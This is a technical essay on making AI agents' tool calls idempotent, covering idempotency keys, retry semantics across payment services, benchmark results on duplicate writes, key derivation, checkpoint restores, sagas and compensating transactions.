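Jessitron (2013), in *Idempotence in math and computing*, points out that programmers use the word "idempotent" loosely. In mathematics, a function is idempotent if applying it to its own output returns the same output, or f(f(x)) = f(x). A charge call doesn't directly fit this definition because it takes a customer and an amount but returns a receipt, which can't serve as its next input. The formula still works if x stands for the service's data and the customer and amount stay fixed.

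An idempotent operation doesn't have to return the same reply each time, be read-only or be reversible.

| Operation | Idempotent? | Same reply to a repeat? | Read-only? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the customer's charges | Yes | Not if a new charge has appeared | Yes | Nothing to reverse |
| Delete a saved card | Yes | Often not, as the second reply may be "not found" | No | No |
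| Set the end date to 31 December | Yes | Usually | No | Yes, if someone kept the old date |
| Add $100 to a balance and reply "OK" | No | Yes | No | Yes, by subtracting $100 |

If an agent deletes a card but the reply is lost, a second attempt returns "not found", which looks like a failure even though the card is gone.

The current HTTP standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), also defines idempotence by the intended effect on the server. It counts GET, PUT and DELETE requests as idempotent, but not POST or PATCH. Services usually create charges with POST, so the standard does not protect the renewal. It also forbids proxies, which relay requests between client and server, from automatically retrying non-idempotent requests, as ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?* explains.

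### When another write comes in between

The formula covers a repeat that directly follows the original, but another program may change the same data between the two requests. Suppose an agent sets the balance of a gift card to $100 and gets a timeout, although the write went through. The customer spends $60, leaving $40. The agent then repeats its request, which resets the balance to $100 and costs the company $60.

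Let f be the agent's action and g the purchase that happens before the retry. The retry is harmless only if f(g(f(x))) = g(f(x)), which f(f(x)) = f(x) doesn't guarantee. In *Faux idempotence*, engmark jokes that almost every attempt to apply X twice turns into X, Y, X, where Y is outside the programmer's control. The same problem can occur without a retry if the original write commits after someone else's newer one.

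### Ways to make a write idempotent

Some operations are naturally idempotent. AWS lists permanently shutting down a rented server as idempotent by default, while certain other calls need a "client token", its name for an idempotency key. Developers can sometimes redesign an operation to make it idempotent, for example by replacing "extend the subscription by a year" with "set the end date to 31 December 2027". In LIMBO, frontier models never duplicated a naturally idempotent write after a fault in which the write fully or partly took effect.

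A conditional write takes effect only if the data is still in a stated condition. The agent could ask the service to set the gift card to $100 only if its record is at version 7. The write moves the record to version 8, so a repeat fails and doesn't erase the customer's $60 purchase. The version number must never return to an earlier value. If the condition were "the balance is zero", it would become true again once the customer spent the whole card, and a repeat would refill it.

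A conditional write may still leave the agent unsure whether its first attempt worked. When the repeat fails, either the agent's first attempt or another program may have changed the version. The agent then has to read the record, and even that may not show which one changed it.

A uniqueness constraint is a database rule that no two rows may have the same value in a given column or set of columns. If the payments table allows only one renewal per subscription per year, the database rejects a second one no matter who sends it. This works even if the caller sends no idempotency key, but the designer must know in advance what should never happen twice.

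For a charge that could legitimately occur twice, the service can use an idempotency key. It keeps a set K of the keys it has acted on. A request to add 100 under key k then does the following:

f(x, K) = (x + 100, K ∪ {k}) if k is not in K, and (x, K) if it is.

The second application finds k in the set and changes nothing, even after another client's write, as long as k stays in the set. A key therefore also solves the gift card problem, so adding one makes "Set the balance to 100" safer.

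### What the server does with a key

Brandur, in *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres*, describes how to build this with an ordinary database. Applied to the renewal charge, and assuming for now that the charge is just a row in the service's own database, the procedure is roughly:

1. The service looks for the key among those that the same account has used.
2. If the key is new, the service reserves it by storing it with the request's parameters and marking it as in progress.
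3. If the key exists but the parameters have changed, the service rejects the request.
4. If an earlier request with the key is still running, the service returns a conflict error.
5. If the earlier request has finished, the service returns the stored reply.
6. If nothing is running and the work is unfinished, the service makes the charge, stores the reply and marks the key as finished, all in one database transaction.
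7. A separate program deletes old keys.

When two copies of a request arrive at the same moment, a lookup for each may find no existing key. A uniqueness constraint on the key lets only one of them reserve it. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, part of its guidance on agents, recommends a conditional write for the same purpose.

Comparing the parameters protects the agent from a misleading reply. If the agent reused the key from a $1,200 charge for a $1,500 charge, and the service returned the original reply without comparing the two requests, the agent could treat the larger amount as collected.

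When a request returns a conflict error because the original is still in progress, Stripe advises the caller to wait and then repeat the request with the same key and parameters. A new key could start a second charge while the first is still running.

### Saving the key and the charge together

The transaction in step 6 matters because if the server saved the key and the charge separately, a crash between the two saves would leave one without the other.

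| What the service saves first | What exists after the crash | What a repeat does |
|---|---|---|
| The charge | A charge but no key | Charges the customer again |
| The key, marked as finished | A key but no charge | Returns a success, and the customer never pays |
| Both in one transaction | Both or neither | Returns the stored reply, or makes the charge for the first time |

AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* tells developers to keep the record of the idempotency key and all changes made under it consistent and atomic, meaning either everything takes effect or nothing does.

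A database transaction can't include a change in another company's system. Brandur's example is an app that sells rides and charges customers through Stripe. The server saves its progress at named recovery points, such as "ride created" and "charge created", and commits its own data before it calls Stripe. If it crashes while waiting for Stripe's reply, the customer's retry resumes from "ride created" and calls Stripe again with the same key. Stripe recognises the repeat, so the customer pays once.

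The app emails receipts through a queue. The server adds the email job in the same transaction that completes the request, so it can't complete the request and lose the job. But the program that works through the queue could send the email and crash before recording that it did. It would then send a second receipt unless the mail service detects duplicates.

In the article's code, the server stores a 503 as the final reply if the call to Stripe fails for any reason other than a card error. It does this even after a timeout, when the charge may have gone through. Every retry then gets the same 503 without reaching Stripe, although the article says clients can keep retrying until the charge succeeds. A server should mark a request as finished only when the outcome is known.

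### What a repeat gets back

Services differ in how they respond to a repeated request, especially when the first attempt ended in an error. Stripe alone has two sets of rules, described in its *Idempotent requests* and *API v2 overview*. The table compares them with the rules in Ripple's *Idempotency* and with Lead Bank's rules.

| Service | Repeat after a success | Repeat after an error |
|---|---|---|
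| Stripe, version 1 | Returns the saved reply | Returns the saved error, even a 500, if execution had begun |
| Stripe, version 2 | Changes nothing and returns an updated reply | Tries to complete the failed work and returns a new reply |
| Ripple | Returns the saved reply | Executes the request again |
| Lead Bank | Returns the original reply | May execute the request again, depending on the error |

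Under version 1, which covers most of Stripe's existing interface, an agent that loses a reply can repeat the request and receive the reply it missed. If the reply was a 500, repeating the request gives the agent no new information, because Stripe returns the same 500 whether or not the charge exists. Stripe tells callers not to try a new key until they have established the outcome by retrieving the charge, inspecting the request in Stripe's dashboard or using the notifications Stripe sends about new objects.

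Retrying after an error, as Ripple does, gives the agent another chance to complete the task. But it is safe only if the error proves that the first attempt had no effect, or if the service can detect which parts it has already done.

A common standard for idempotency keys is still unfinished. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes one through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Version 08, a working-group draft dated 22 October 2026, expires on 25 April 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. The wording on how a service should respond when a completed request is repeated is still open for discussion.

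The draft recommends code 400 when a required key is missing, 409 when the first request is still running, and 422 when the parameters have changed. To detect changed parameters, a service may compare fingerprints of the requests, such as checksums of all or part of their contents. Brandur's server returns 409 for both a running request and changed parameters, so an agent would have to read the error message to know whether to wait or correct its request. Services also differ in how they name the key or where they put it. Stripe and Adyen use "Idempotency-Key", PayPal uses "PayPal-Request-Id", and Square puts the key in the request body.

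### Why keys are enough

Li's Proposition 2 sets out when keys guarantee an exactly-once effect in all five outcome states. The service must execute each key at most once and return the original outcome to repeats. If a fault interrupts a batch, a repeat with the same key must resume where the batch stopped. The agent must resend the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement.

The proof is short:

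1. The original request, every retry and any extra copy made by the network carry the same key. The service executes that key at most once, so there is at most one charge.
2. The agent stops only when it receives an acknowledgement, and the service sends one only if the charge exists. There is therefore at least one charge.
3. At most one and at least one means exactly one.

The agent never has to work out which of the five states it is in, so Proposition 1's limit on checking doesn't apply.

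The second step of the proof depends on an acknowledgement eventually arriving, so the network has to recover and the service has to be able to complete the charge. Stripe's version 1 doesn't always meet this condition. If the first attempt fails with a 500 before taking any money, resending with the same key returns the same 500 for as long as Stripe keeps the key. The key still prevents a second charge, but the customer may not pay at all. Version 2 comes closer to Li's assumptions because a repeat can complete the failed work. But if the bank declines the card, resending won't collect the money, and the agent should accept the refusal.

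### LIMBO with a key on every write

In LIMBO's standard version, only two of the eleven non-idempotent kinds of write accept an idempotency key. Li also ran four models on a version where all eleven did. The tool descriptions explained the new parameter, and nothing else changed. Agents attached a key in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

The last column of the table adds a guard, software that attaches keys automatically and checks for an earlier effect before allowing an identical write.

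| Fault | Duplicates, standard version | Duplicates, keys on every write | Duplicates, keys and guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| HTTP 500 after the write completed | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The guard could not replace the missing keys. In the standard version, agents with the guard still caused duplicates in 68% of late commits and 74% of redeliveries. With both the guard and keys on every write, exactly-once success reached 99%.

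When a service accepts idempotency keys, a careful agent can retry without first checking whether its action went through. In one trace, Claude Opus 5.5 publishes an announcement on a simulated Mastodon, which accepts keys, and gets a timeout although the post went through. It immediately publishes again without looking for the first post. The service recognises the key, so the announcement appears only once, whereas the same retry on LinkedIn would have created a duplicate.

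Most of the remaining late-commit duplicates came from agents that sent a key too late. Li examined the cases in which an agent repeated a write that was still on its way. When the agent reused the original key (432 cases), there were no duplicates. When the first attempt had carried no key (56 cases), 68% ended in a duplicate. In two cases the agent made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both ended in a duplicate. Adding a key after the timeout doesn't prevent a duplicate, because the original request carried no key for the service to match.

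The improvement also held in production harnesses. Li ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the minimal harness and three production ones, and it caused duplicates in 35% to 37% of episodes in the standard version. With keys on every write, it caused none in any harness, even without the guard.

These results come from services that always honour their keys and agents instructed to act exactly once. They show that current models will use keys when the tool description offers them, but a real service may implement them less reliably.

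### Protection when nothing seems wrong

Idempotency keys also work under redelivery, when the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to retry or check. In the standard version, duplicates occurred in 74% of redelivery episodes with GPT-6 Astra and 75% with the much weaker GPT-5.4 mini.

Even Li's reference policy that could see requests in flight reached only 87% exactly-once success across all faults. Of the 105 episodes in which it produced a duplicate, 95% involved redelivery of a write that accepted no idempotency key.

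If both copies of a request carry the same idempotency key, the service executes only the first. The agent therefore has to attach a key to every write that accepts one, including those that seem to succeed the first time.

### When the service deletes the key

Proposition 2 assumes that the service still has the key whenever a copy arrives. Real services delete old keys to save space. Stripe's version 1 keeps them for at least 24 hours, and version 2 recognises repeats for 30 days. Lead Bank's keys expire after 48 hours, and the caller can then reuse them for another request.

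Suppose the service keeps keys for a time R, the agent sends its last retry at time r after the first request, and no request takes longer than Δ to take effect. The last copy can then take effect as late as r + Δ, so the key protects the customer if

r + Δ < R.

An agent using keys therefore still needs an in-flight bound, but the bound can be loose. Although waiting an hour before every retry would be impractical for many tasks, an agent with a 24-hour key and a one-hour bound can retry at once and keep trying for almost 23 hours.

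An agent that pauses for human approval can easily exceed this limit. Suppose the renewal charge times out on Friday at 17:00, and a manager approves a retry on Monday morning. Stripe may have deleted the key on Saturday evening, so the same request with the same key could create a second charge. Stripe advises callers not to retry after 24 hours with either the old key or a new one, but to find out what happened, contacting its support staff if necessary. Brandur suggests keeping keys for about 72 hours, partly so that developers can fix errors from a Friday software release on Monday.

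Protection against duplicates may last for less time in a test system than in production. Checkout.com's *Idempotency* (2024) gives a default of 24 hours in production but only 120 seconds in its sandbox, or test environment. An agent that waited five minutes before retrying could create duplicates in the sandbox that production would have prevented.

Keys can also have a limited geographical scope. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* describes one type of request to launch a server where a token prevents duplicates only within a single "availability zone", a separate part of a region's data centres. The same token in another zone launches another server, so an agent that responds to a timeout by trying a different zone could end up with two servers.

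### Services further down the chain

A payment service may charge a customer twice even when the agent uses its key correctly and the service recognises it. Suppose the service asks a bank to take the $1,200, gets no reply and asks again without a key. The bank may make two payments while the payment service lists only one charge, so the agent can't detect the duplicate from the list it can read.

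AWS advises passing the key to every downstream service, each of which must also prevent duplicates. Passing it on doesn't help if the next service ignores it, as most of those in UndoBench did. Brandur's app sends Stripe a key made from its own database record rather than the customer's original key, because two customers might choose the same key.

Even if every service uses keys to execute each request only once, the requests may take effect in the wrong order. In a newsletter on idempotence, dtornow225 describes a worker that takes a money transfer from a queue and crashes before acknowledging it. The queue later releases the transfer again, perhaps after other transfers. Suppose an account holds $100, and a $50 deposit is supposed to arrive before a $150 withdrawal. If the deposit is delayed and the withdrawal runs first, the account is overdrawn, although each transfer runs exactly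 once. The service needs a separate rule to check the balance or preserve the order.

### Services that accept no key

An agent can't tell from an ordinary reply whether a service used its key. LIMBO's publishing tool accepts a key for all four social platforms, but only Mastodon honours it. If the agent sends a key to LinkedIn, it gets no protection against duplicates, and no error tells it so. Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't assume a server will respect a key unless it already knows the server's rules. The tool contract therefore has to state which writes use keys, for how long and within what scope.

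Without a key, software that manages retries must risk either repeating an action or leaving it undone. AWS offers two settings for steps in long-running programs. By default, a step may run several times, which suits idempotent operations and calls that accept a key. The other setting runs a step at most once. AWS recommends it for actions such as sending a one-off text message or posting to a service that isn't idempotent, though an interruption may then leave the message unsent.

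Brandur similarly recommends recording a timed-out call as permanently failed if the service accepts no key and the operation isn't idempotent, unless the service explicitly indicates that a retry is safe. This prevents duplicates, but "failed" is the wrong label for a message that may have been sent. If the email service accepts no key and the renewal receipt times out, the harness should record the outcome as unknown and not resend the receipt until someone finds out whether the customer received it.

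## When two requests count as the same action

An idempotency key prevents a second charge only if the retry carries the same key as the original. Ordinary software can easily ensure this by saving the request and resending it if no reply arrives. A language model usually retries by writing a new tool call, which may differ from the first in its wording, field order or a reference number that the model made up.

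Such differences appear even in simple calls. In one of Li's traces, Claude Opus 5.5 lists recent LinkedIn posts twice. The first call gives the platform and then the number of posts, and the second gives them in the opposite order. The difference doesn't matter when the call only reads data. But a model that sends the renewal receipt twice might open the first email with "Thank you for renewing" and the second with "Your renewal is confirmed", and the mail service would have no obvious reason to treat them as the same email.

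Reducing the randomness in the model's output doesn't reliably prevent this. Zheng, Yang and colleagues point out in *ACRFence* (2026) that rounding differences in graphics processors can change a model's text even at the least random setting.

### Why the contents are not enough

A key therefore works only if the model, the harness or the service correctly decides whether two requests express one intention. If one intention gets two keys, the customer may pay twice. If two intentions share a key, the service skips a payment that the customer wanted. These pairs of requests are a useful test:

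- A customer sends a friend $50 and, an hour later, sends the same friend another $50. The requests may be identical, but the customer wants two payments.
- The $1,200 renewal charge times out. The agent then finds that the customer had a discount, and sends a charge for $1,100. The requests differ, but the customer should pay only once.
- Two agents receive the task of renewing the same subscription, and neither knows about the other. The customer should still pay only once.

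A method that looks only at what a request contains cannot distinguish a retry from a request for a second, identical gift. Suppose the first gift goes through but the reply is lost, and the agent then sends the same request again. It may be retrying, or the customer may have asked for another gift. A rule based on the text has to treat both cases the same way, so it will either pay the first gift twice when the agent is retrying or skip the second gift when the customer wants one.

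*Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (Featonby, 2021) describes the same difficulty at Amazon. A service could assume that identical requests from one caller are duplicates, but a caller who sends two identical requests for a server may want two servers. Amazon prefers that callers supply an identifier that makes their intention clear.

### Hashing the request

Many tools nevertheless compute the key from the request with a hash function, which turns data into a short code. The same data always gives the same code, and almost any change to the data gives a different one.

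AWS's *Idempotency*, a guide to one of its programming libraries, describes how the library hashes the entire incoming request by default, so a changed HTTP header would be enough to make the operation run again. Extra spaces can have the same effect if the library treats the request as plain text. Developers can avoid this by hashing only selected fields, such as the customer and the product.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed interface for business agents, also computes keys from selected fields. A tool returns its first result to any later request with the same key, for 24 hours by default. If the renewal receipt's key depended only on the recipient and the order number, the model could reword the email without sending a second one. But if a gift's key depended only on the recipient and the amount, the second $50 gift would have the same key as the first. The tool would return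 the first gift's success, and the agent would report two gifts when the friend had received one.

A service can at least make this mistake visible. Authorize.net's *Error 11 A duplicate transaction has been submitted* (2025) explains that the payment gateway rejects a transaction if it received a matching one within the last few minutes. The gateway compares fields including the card number, amount and invoice number, so a caller can distinguish two gifts by giving them different invoice numbers.

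The agent still has to interpret the rejection correctly. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* advises developers to treat a duplicate-request error on a retry as a success, because it usually means that the first attempt went through. This is sensible for a retry, but an agent that treated the second gift's rejection as a success would report a payment that never happened.

Correcting an amount is awkward whether or not the hash includes it. If it does, the corrected $1,100 charge gets a new key, and the customer may pay $2,300 in total. If it doesn't, the corrected charge gets the old key, and a tool that returned the stored result without comparing amounts would report success even though the customer had been charged $100 too much.

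### Adding the time

Mansoor and colleagues include the time in the key for their checking wrapper:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket).

The payload is the content of the request, and a timestamp bucket is a fixed interval, such as 14:00 to 15:00. Identical requests from one agent get the same key only if they fall in the same bucket, so a charge sent at 14:59 and retried at 15:01 would get two different keys.

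The wrapper avoids this during its own retries because it uses the one key it receives for every attempt. The boundary matters if software computes the key again, such as when the model makes a new call or the harness restarts.

Suppose each bucket lasts B minutes and the first request is equally likely to arrive at any point in a bucket. A retry t minutes later, where t is less than B, has a t/B chance of getting a new key. Two intended payments s minutes apart have a 1 − s/B chance of sharing a key, or no chance if s is at least B.

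| Bucket length | Chance that a retry after 2 minutes gets a new key | Chance that a second gift after an hour shares the first one's key |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 3% | 0% |
| 2 hours | 2% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 0.1% | 96% |

One-hour buckets work well here because the retry comes much sooner than the second gift. If a manager had to approve the retry and took 45 minutes, the chance of the retry getting a new key would rise to 75%.

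A time limit that starts with the first request keeps matching from depending on luck. AWS's library works roughly like this, with a default limit of one hour, so a retry after two minutes always matches. But the developer still has to choose a limit longer than the delay before any retry and shorter than the gap between any two intended payments, and there may be no such limit.

The formula also includes the agent's identity, so two agents that send the same renewal charge at the same moment get different keys, and the customer pays twice.

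### Identifiers for attempts and tool calls

A random identifier distinguishes the two gifts, and the draft standard by Jena and colleagues recommends one. But the caller has to save the identifier and reuse it for each retry. If the code generates a new value for every attempt, the service processes every retry as a new action.

The harness could instead use the identifier that comes with each of the model's tool calls for matching results to calls. This identifier stays the same when the harness or a library beneath it resends the request. But if the model reads "request timed out" and makes the call again, the new call gets a new identifier.

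This choice matters in the earlier example of stacked retries, where the library, the harness and the model each made up to three attempts, so the service could receive 27 requests for one renewal. If the service executes only one request per key, the number of charges can't exceed the number of different keys.

| When the software creates a new key | Most charges from 27 requests |
|---|---|
| For every request | 27 |
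| For every call to the library | 9 |
| For every tool call by the model | 3 |
| Once, when the agent plans the charge | 1 |

### Choosing the identifier before acting

AWS describes how to keep one key in a long-running program that saves the result of each step. After an interruption, the program runs again from the beginning but reuses the saved results. The developer generates the key in its own step and passes it to the step that makes the charge. If the program crashes before it saves the key, it can safely generate another, because it hasn't sent a charge. A key generated outside a saved step changes when the program runs again, so the service can't recognise the repeated charge.

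The key can also come from the step itself. One of AWS's examples uses the step's identifier, which stays the same each time the program runs. tianpan.co's *exactly once was hard before your agent could retry itself* (2026) recommends deriving the key from the action's position in the workflow.

A step's position works well as a key if a developer fixed the order of the steps, but a model may change its plan halfway through. Suppose the renewal charge is step three, and after a timeout the model inserts a search for discounts before it. The charge becomes step four and gets a new key, while the search gets the charge's old one. A safer design would give each planned action its own identifier, which stays with the action when the plan changes.

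The harness should save the whole request along with the key. If the model rewords the receipt and sends it under the original key, a service that compares the contents will reject it. This prevents a second email, but if the first never went out, the customer gets no receipt at all. Resending the saved request avoids the problem.

The rejection is useful for the corrected amount because it shows that the agent must settle what happened to the $1,200 charge before collecting a different amount. If that charge went through, the agent needs to refund the customer $100. If it failed and can no longer go through, the agent can charge $1,100 under a new key.

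Two agents can share a key only if it comes from something they have in common. Google's *Request identification* lists removing duplicates from parallel processes as one use of request identifiers. For the renewal, whoever assigns the task could attach an order number, and each agent could combine it with the action's name, such as "charge" or "receipt".

The next table compares the methods for the case where the first attempt took effect and the service honours keys but rejects a reused key if the request has changed.

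| Source of the key | Reworded receipt | Two $50 gifts | Charge corrected from $1,200 to $1,100 | Two agents, one renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (What the customer wants) | One email | Two payments | One charge | One charge |
| New random value for each attempt | Two emails | Two payments | Two charges | Two charges |
| Hash of all the arguments | Two emails | One payment | Two charges | One charge if the requests match exactly |
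| Hash with agent and time bucket | Two emails | One payment or two, depending on the bucket | Two charges | Two charges |
| The model's tool-call identifier | Two emails | Two payments | Two charges | Two charges |
| Identifier from the agent's plan | One email | Two payments | One charge, then a rejection | Two charges |
| Order number and action name | One email | Two payments | One charge, then a rejection | One charge |

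Order numbers can also miss duplicates. A customer who clicks "renew" twice because the page is slow may create two orders for one renewal. For subscriptions, a key based on the subscription and the year would catch the duplicate. Gifts have no equivalent key, so the company might have to ask whether the customer wanted two.

Keys that people can read can also be easy to guess. In another of Li's traces, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 retries a post with the descriptive key "lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon". Jena and colleagues warn that guessable keys could expose one client's stored replies to another. They recommend that the service combine each key with information about the client that only the service knows.

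### What happens when the agent remembers its key

Agents in LIMBO caused no duplicates when they repeated a late write with its original key. Once they had used a key, they changed it in only two of 434 cases. About 38 of the 40 duplicates came from first attempts that had no key. Some of these runs included Li's guard, which attaches keys automatically, so the figures don't measure the models' own consistency.

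Li suggests that the harness keep one key for each intention and replace any key the model supplies on a retry. This would also protect against the mistake Liu and colleagues observed, in which a misleading label led a model to use the wrong key.

To do this, the harness has to recognise a retry. LIMBO's tool contracts help by listing the fields that identify a write's intent, but the two gifts would have the same recipient and amount, so those fields may not distinguish them. The harness could also check the outcome of the first request. If the service confirmed the first gift, a second request is probably a new gift and should get a new key. If the first gift timed out, the harness can't tell whether the second is a retry, so it should reuse the old key or ask the customer. Matching requests would then need special treatment only while an earlier outcome was unknown.

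### When a restore erases the reference

This works only if the agent or its harness still has the original key. Many agent frameworks can save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state at one moment, and restore it after a crash. Restoring it reverts the agent's record but not the outside world. If the agent made a payment after the checkpoint, the restored record doesn't include it.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with an agent that made payments through a simulated bank. The bank used a reference in each request to recognise repeats. After a restore, the agent generated a new reference and paid again. This produced a duplicate payment in all 10 trials with a restore, compared with none of the 10 without one. Zheng and colleagues also treat this as a security problem, because a hostile service could cause it deliberately.

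The experiment used only one model, Qwen3-32B, in the Claude Code harness. More trials of the same kind would probably give the same result, because two randomly generated references almost never match. The paper doesn't report whether the agents in the other 10 trials ever had a reason to retry, so those trials don't show that an agent with a complete record would keep its reference. LIMBO provides better evidence that it would.

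If the harness had saved the reference before the checkpoint, the agent could have reused it after the restore. But restoring to a point before that save would erase the reference, so the harness should store references somewhere that a restore doesn't reset, or derive them from something that existed before the task began, such as the order number.

Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found at least 45 reports of related problems, with some in every framework. These included tools that ran again when an agent resumed, duplicate emails and repeated charges. They found no framework that enforced exactly-once behaviour for tool calls.

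The total overstates how often agents repeated an outside action, because some reports describe other problems. The LiveKit example is about duplicate requests to the language model, which waste money but don't repeat a side effect. The example for OpenAI's agent framework is an error about a duplicate item in a conversation. The number of user reports also depends on how many people use each framework, so the survey shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

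### Asking a second model

Zheng and colleagues propose that software between the agent and its tools keep a log of every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore differences in fields that normally change, such as references and times, and look for differences in those that express the intention, such as the recipient and the amount.

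If the calls meant the same thing, the software would return the logged result without repeating the action. If they differed, it would block the new call, show the agent the earlier one, and require an explicit decision to start a new branch of work. This allows for cases where someone restored the agent to try something different.

The proposal is attractive for free text because a language model could probably recognise two wordings of the renewal receipt as the same email, which a hash of the text can't do. The model could also work with new tools without a developer first listing the important fields. But Zheng and colleagues did not build the system, and they note that the second model might misclassify calls and that an attacker might deceive it.

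A judge model given only two identical calls can't distinguish a retry from a second gift, however capable the model is. It would also need the customer's instructions or the agent's plan. If the plan already lists two gifts with separate identifiers, ordinary software can tell them apart without a judge.

The judge's mistakes would also have different consequences. If it wrongly decided that two calls were different, the software would block the retry, and the customer would pay twice only if the agent then started a new branch. If it wrongly decided that they were the same, the software would return an old success for a new payment, and the agent would have no reason to check whether the new payment had been made.

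Even if the judge correctly identifies a new request as a repeat, the log may not show whether the original action was completed. If the harness crashed before logging the bank's reply, the log would contain the payment request but no result. The software would still need to resend the original request with its original key, or check with the bank whether the payment went through.

For payments, it makes more sense to save the identifier in advance and have ordinary software compare the amount and recipient. A second model would be more useful for emails and support tickets, where the wording varies and the service may not accept a key. If the model found a likely repeat, it could hold the message for someone to check, so that a wrong judgment would delay the message rather than silently discard it.

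## Compensating transactions: offsetting an action that should not stand

Keys and checks can prevent a second charge, but sometimes a charge that shouldn't stand has already gone through. The customer may have paid twice, or paid once for a renewal that then failed. Nobody can erase the payment, but the company can refund it. The refund is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one.

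When a database rolls back an unfinished transaction, it discards the changes, normally before other users can see them, and the data looks as if the transaction had never begun. A compensating transaction such as a refund leaves both the $1,200 charge and the $1,200 refund on the customer's card statement, perhaps several days apart.

### Sagas

Long database transactions hold resources that shorter ones need. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga. Other transactions can run between these steps. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions run to make up for a partial execution.

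The renewal could be a saga with three steps.

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charge $1,200 | Refund $1,200 |
| 2 | Move the subscription's end date | Restore the old end date |
| 3 | Email the receipt | None, though the agent can send a correction |

Suppose the charge goes through but the subscription service rejects the new end date. In backward recovery, the harness compensates for the completed steps, so it refunds the $1,200. If the first two steps had both completed before the agent had to give up, the harness would undo them in reverse order, restoring the old date and then refunding the charge. If it refunded the charge first and then crashed, the customer would keep the new end date without having paid for it.

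In forward recovery, the harness retries the failed step until it succeeds and then continues with the receipt. AWS's *Saga patterns* calls this continuation and calls backward recovery compensation. Forward recovery makes sense if the subscription service is briefly down, and backward recovery if the subscription no longer exists.

Some steps in a saga cannot be undone, and Microsoft calls the point of no return the pivot. Every step before the pivot needs a compensating action, and every step after it has to be idempotent so that the software can repeat it until it succeeds. In the renewal, the receipt is the natural pivot, which is a good reason to send it last.

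Compensation also can't erase what people have already seen. According to arc42's *Saga pattern*, a saga ends either completed or compensated, never rolled back, because it leaves behind audit records and any intermediate states that others observed. A customer who opened the account page between the charge and the refund would have seen a payment for a subscription that never moved.

Both forward and backward recovery depend on the harness having an accurate record of which steps completed. If the request to charge a customer times out, forward recovery may charge the customer twice, and backward recovery may try to refund a payment that doesn't exist.

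### Why a refunded double charge still happened

An effect is reversible if the agent can restore the earlier state and nobody has relied on the change, as with an edit to a draft in a private folder. It is compensable if a later action can offset it but some trace or cost remains, as with a card charge or a hotel booking with a cancellation fee. It is irreversible if no later action can offset it, as when an email reveals confidential information.

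An effect can become harder to undo over time. An operator can easily withdraw a new version of a program a minute after releasing it. A day later, customers may have saved data that the old version can't read.

Refunds show why compensation is a poor substitute for preventing duplicates. Suppose a customer has $2,000 in the bank when the renewal agent charges their debit card $1,200 twice. The account is now $400 overdrawn, and the customer's rent payment fails. The $1,200 refund arrives three days later, but the landlord still charges a late fee. A check of the customer's payments the following week would show the intended net charge of $1,200, but not the harm the duplicate caused.

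This is why LIMBO counts a refunded double charge as a failure, and why an agent shouldn't treat refunds as permission to retry.

### Cancelling a charge that may not exist

Suppose the renewal charge times out and the agent decides to abandon the renewal. It asks the payment service to cancel the charge.

| Seconds | What happens | Charges in place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The harness sends the charge | None |
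| 30 | The harness stops waiting and reports a timeout | None |
| 31 | The harness sends a cancellation, and the service finds nothing to cancel | None |
| 90 | The charge commits | One |

The agent's record now shows that the service answered the cancellation, but the customer has paid $1,200. If the agent had sent a new charge after the cancellation, the customer would have paid twice. The empty result at second 31 is no better evidence than an empty list of charges.

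The service can fix this if the cancellation includes an identifier that the harness gave the original request before sending it. If the service finds no charge with that identifier, it records the request as cancelled. When the charge arrives at second 90, the service finds that record and rejects the charge.

The result is now the same whatever happened to the original request:

- If the charge committed first, the service finds it and reverses it.
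- If the cancellation arrives first, the marker blocks the charge.
- If the charge never arrives, the marker stays in place and does nothing.

Once the service confirms the cancellation, the agent knows the charge won't stand, so it doesn't have to find out which of the three cases occurred.

The agent can then send a new charge with a new identifier. For the earlier customer who was owed a discount, the agent could cancel the $1,200 request by its identifier, wait for confirmation, and then charge $1,100. If the original amount was correct, resending the request with its original identifier is usually better, because a cancellation might reverse a successful payment.

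The service has to look for the charge and store the marker as one indivisible step. Otherwise the charge could commit just after the search and just before the marker appears. The marker also has to outlast the slowest request. If the service handles the cancellation c seconds after the harness sent the charge, keeps the marker for M seconds, and no request takes longer than Δ seconds to take effect, the marker is safe if

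c + M > Δ.

With a marker that lasts an hour, a charge that takes two hours would still go through.

### Empty cancellations and late tries

Developers of distributed transactions ran into the same race in a protocol called try-confirm-cancel. Apache Seata's *Introduction to TCC Theory and Design Implementation Guide* explains the protocol using a service that has to take $30 from an account holding $100. The Try step checks the balance and freezes $30. Confirm takes the frozen money, and Cancel releases it. A coordinator calls Try on every service involved. If every Try succeeds, it calls Confirm on each service. Otherwise, it calls Cancel.

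If a Try call times out, the coordinator sends a Cancel, which may reach a service that never received the Try. The guide advises the service to report success for this empty cancellation, since it has nothing to release. But if the Try was only delayed and arrives after the Cancel, the service freezes $30 that no later Confirm or Cancel will release. The service therefore also has to refuse the late Try.

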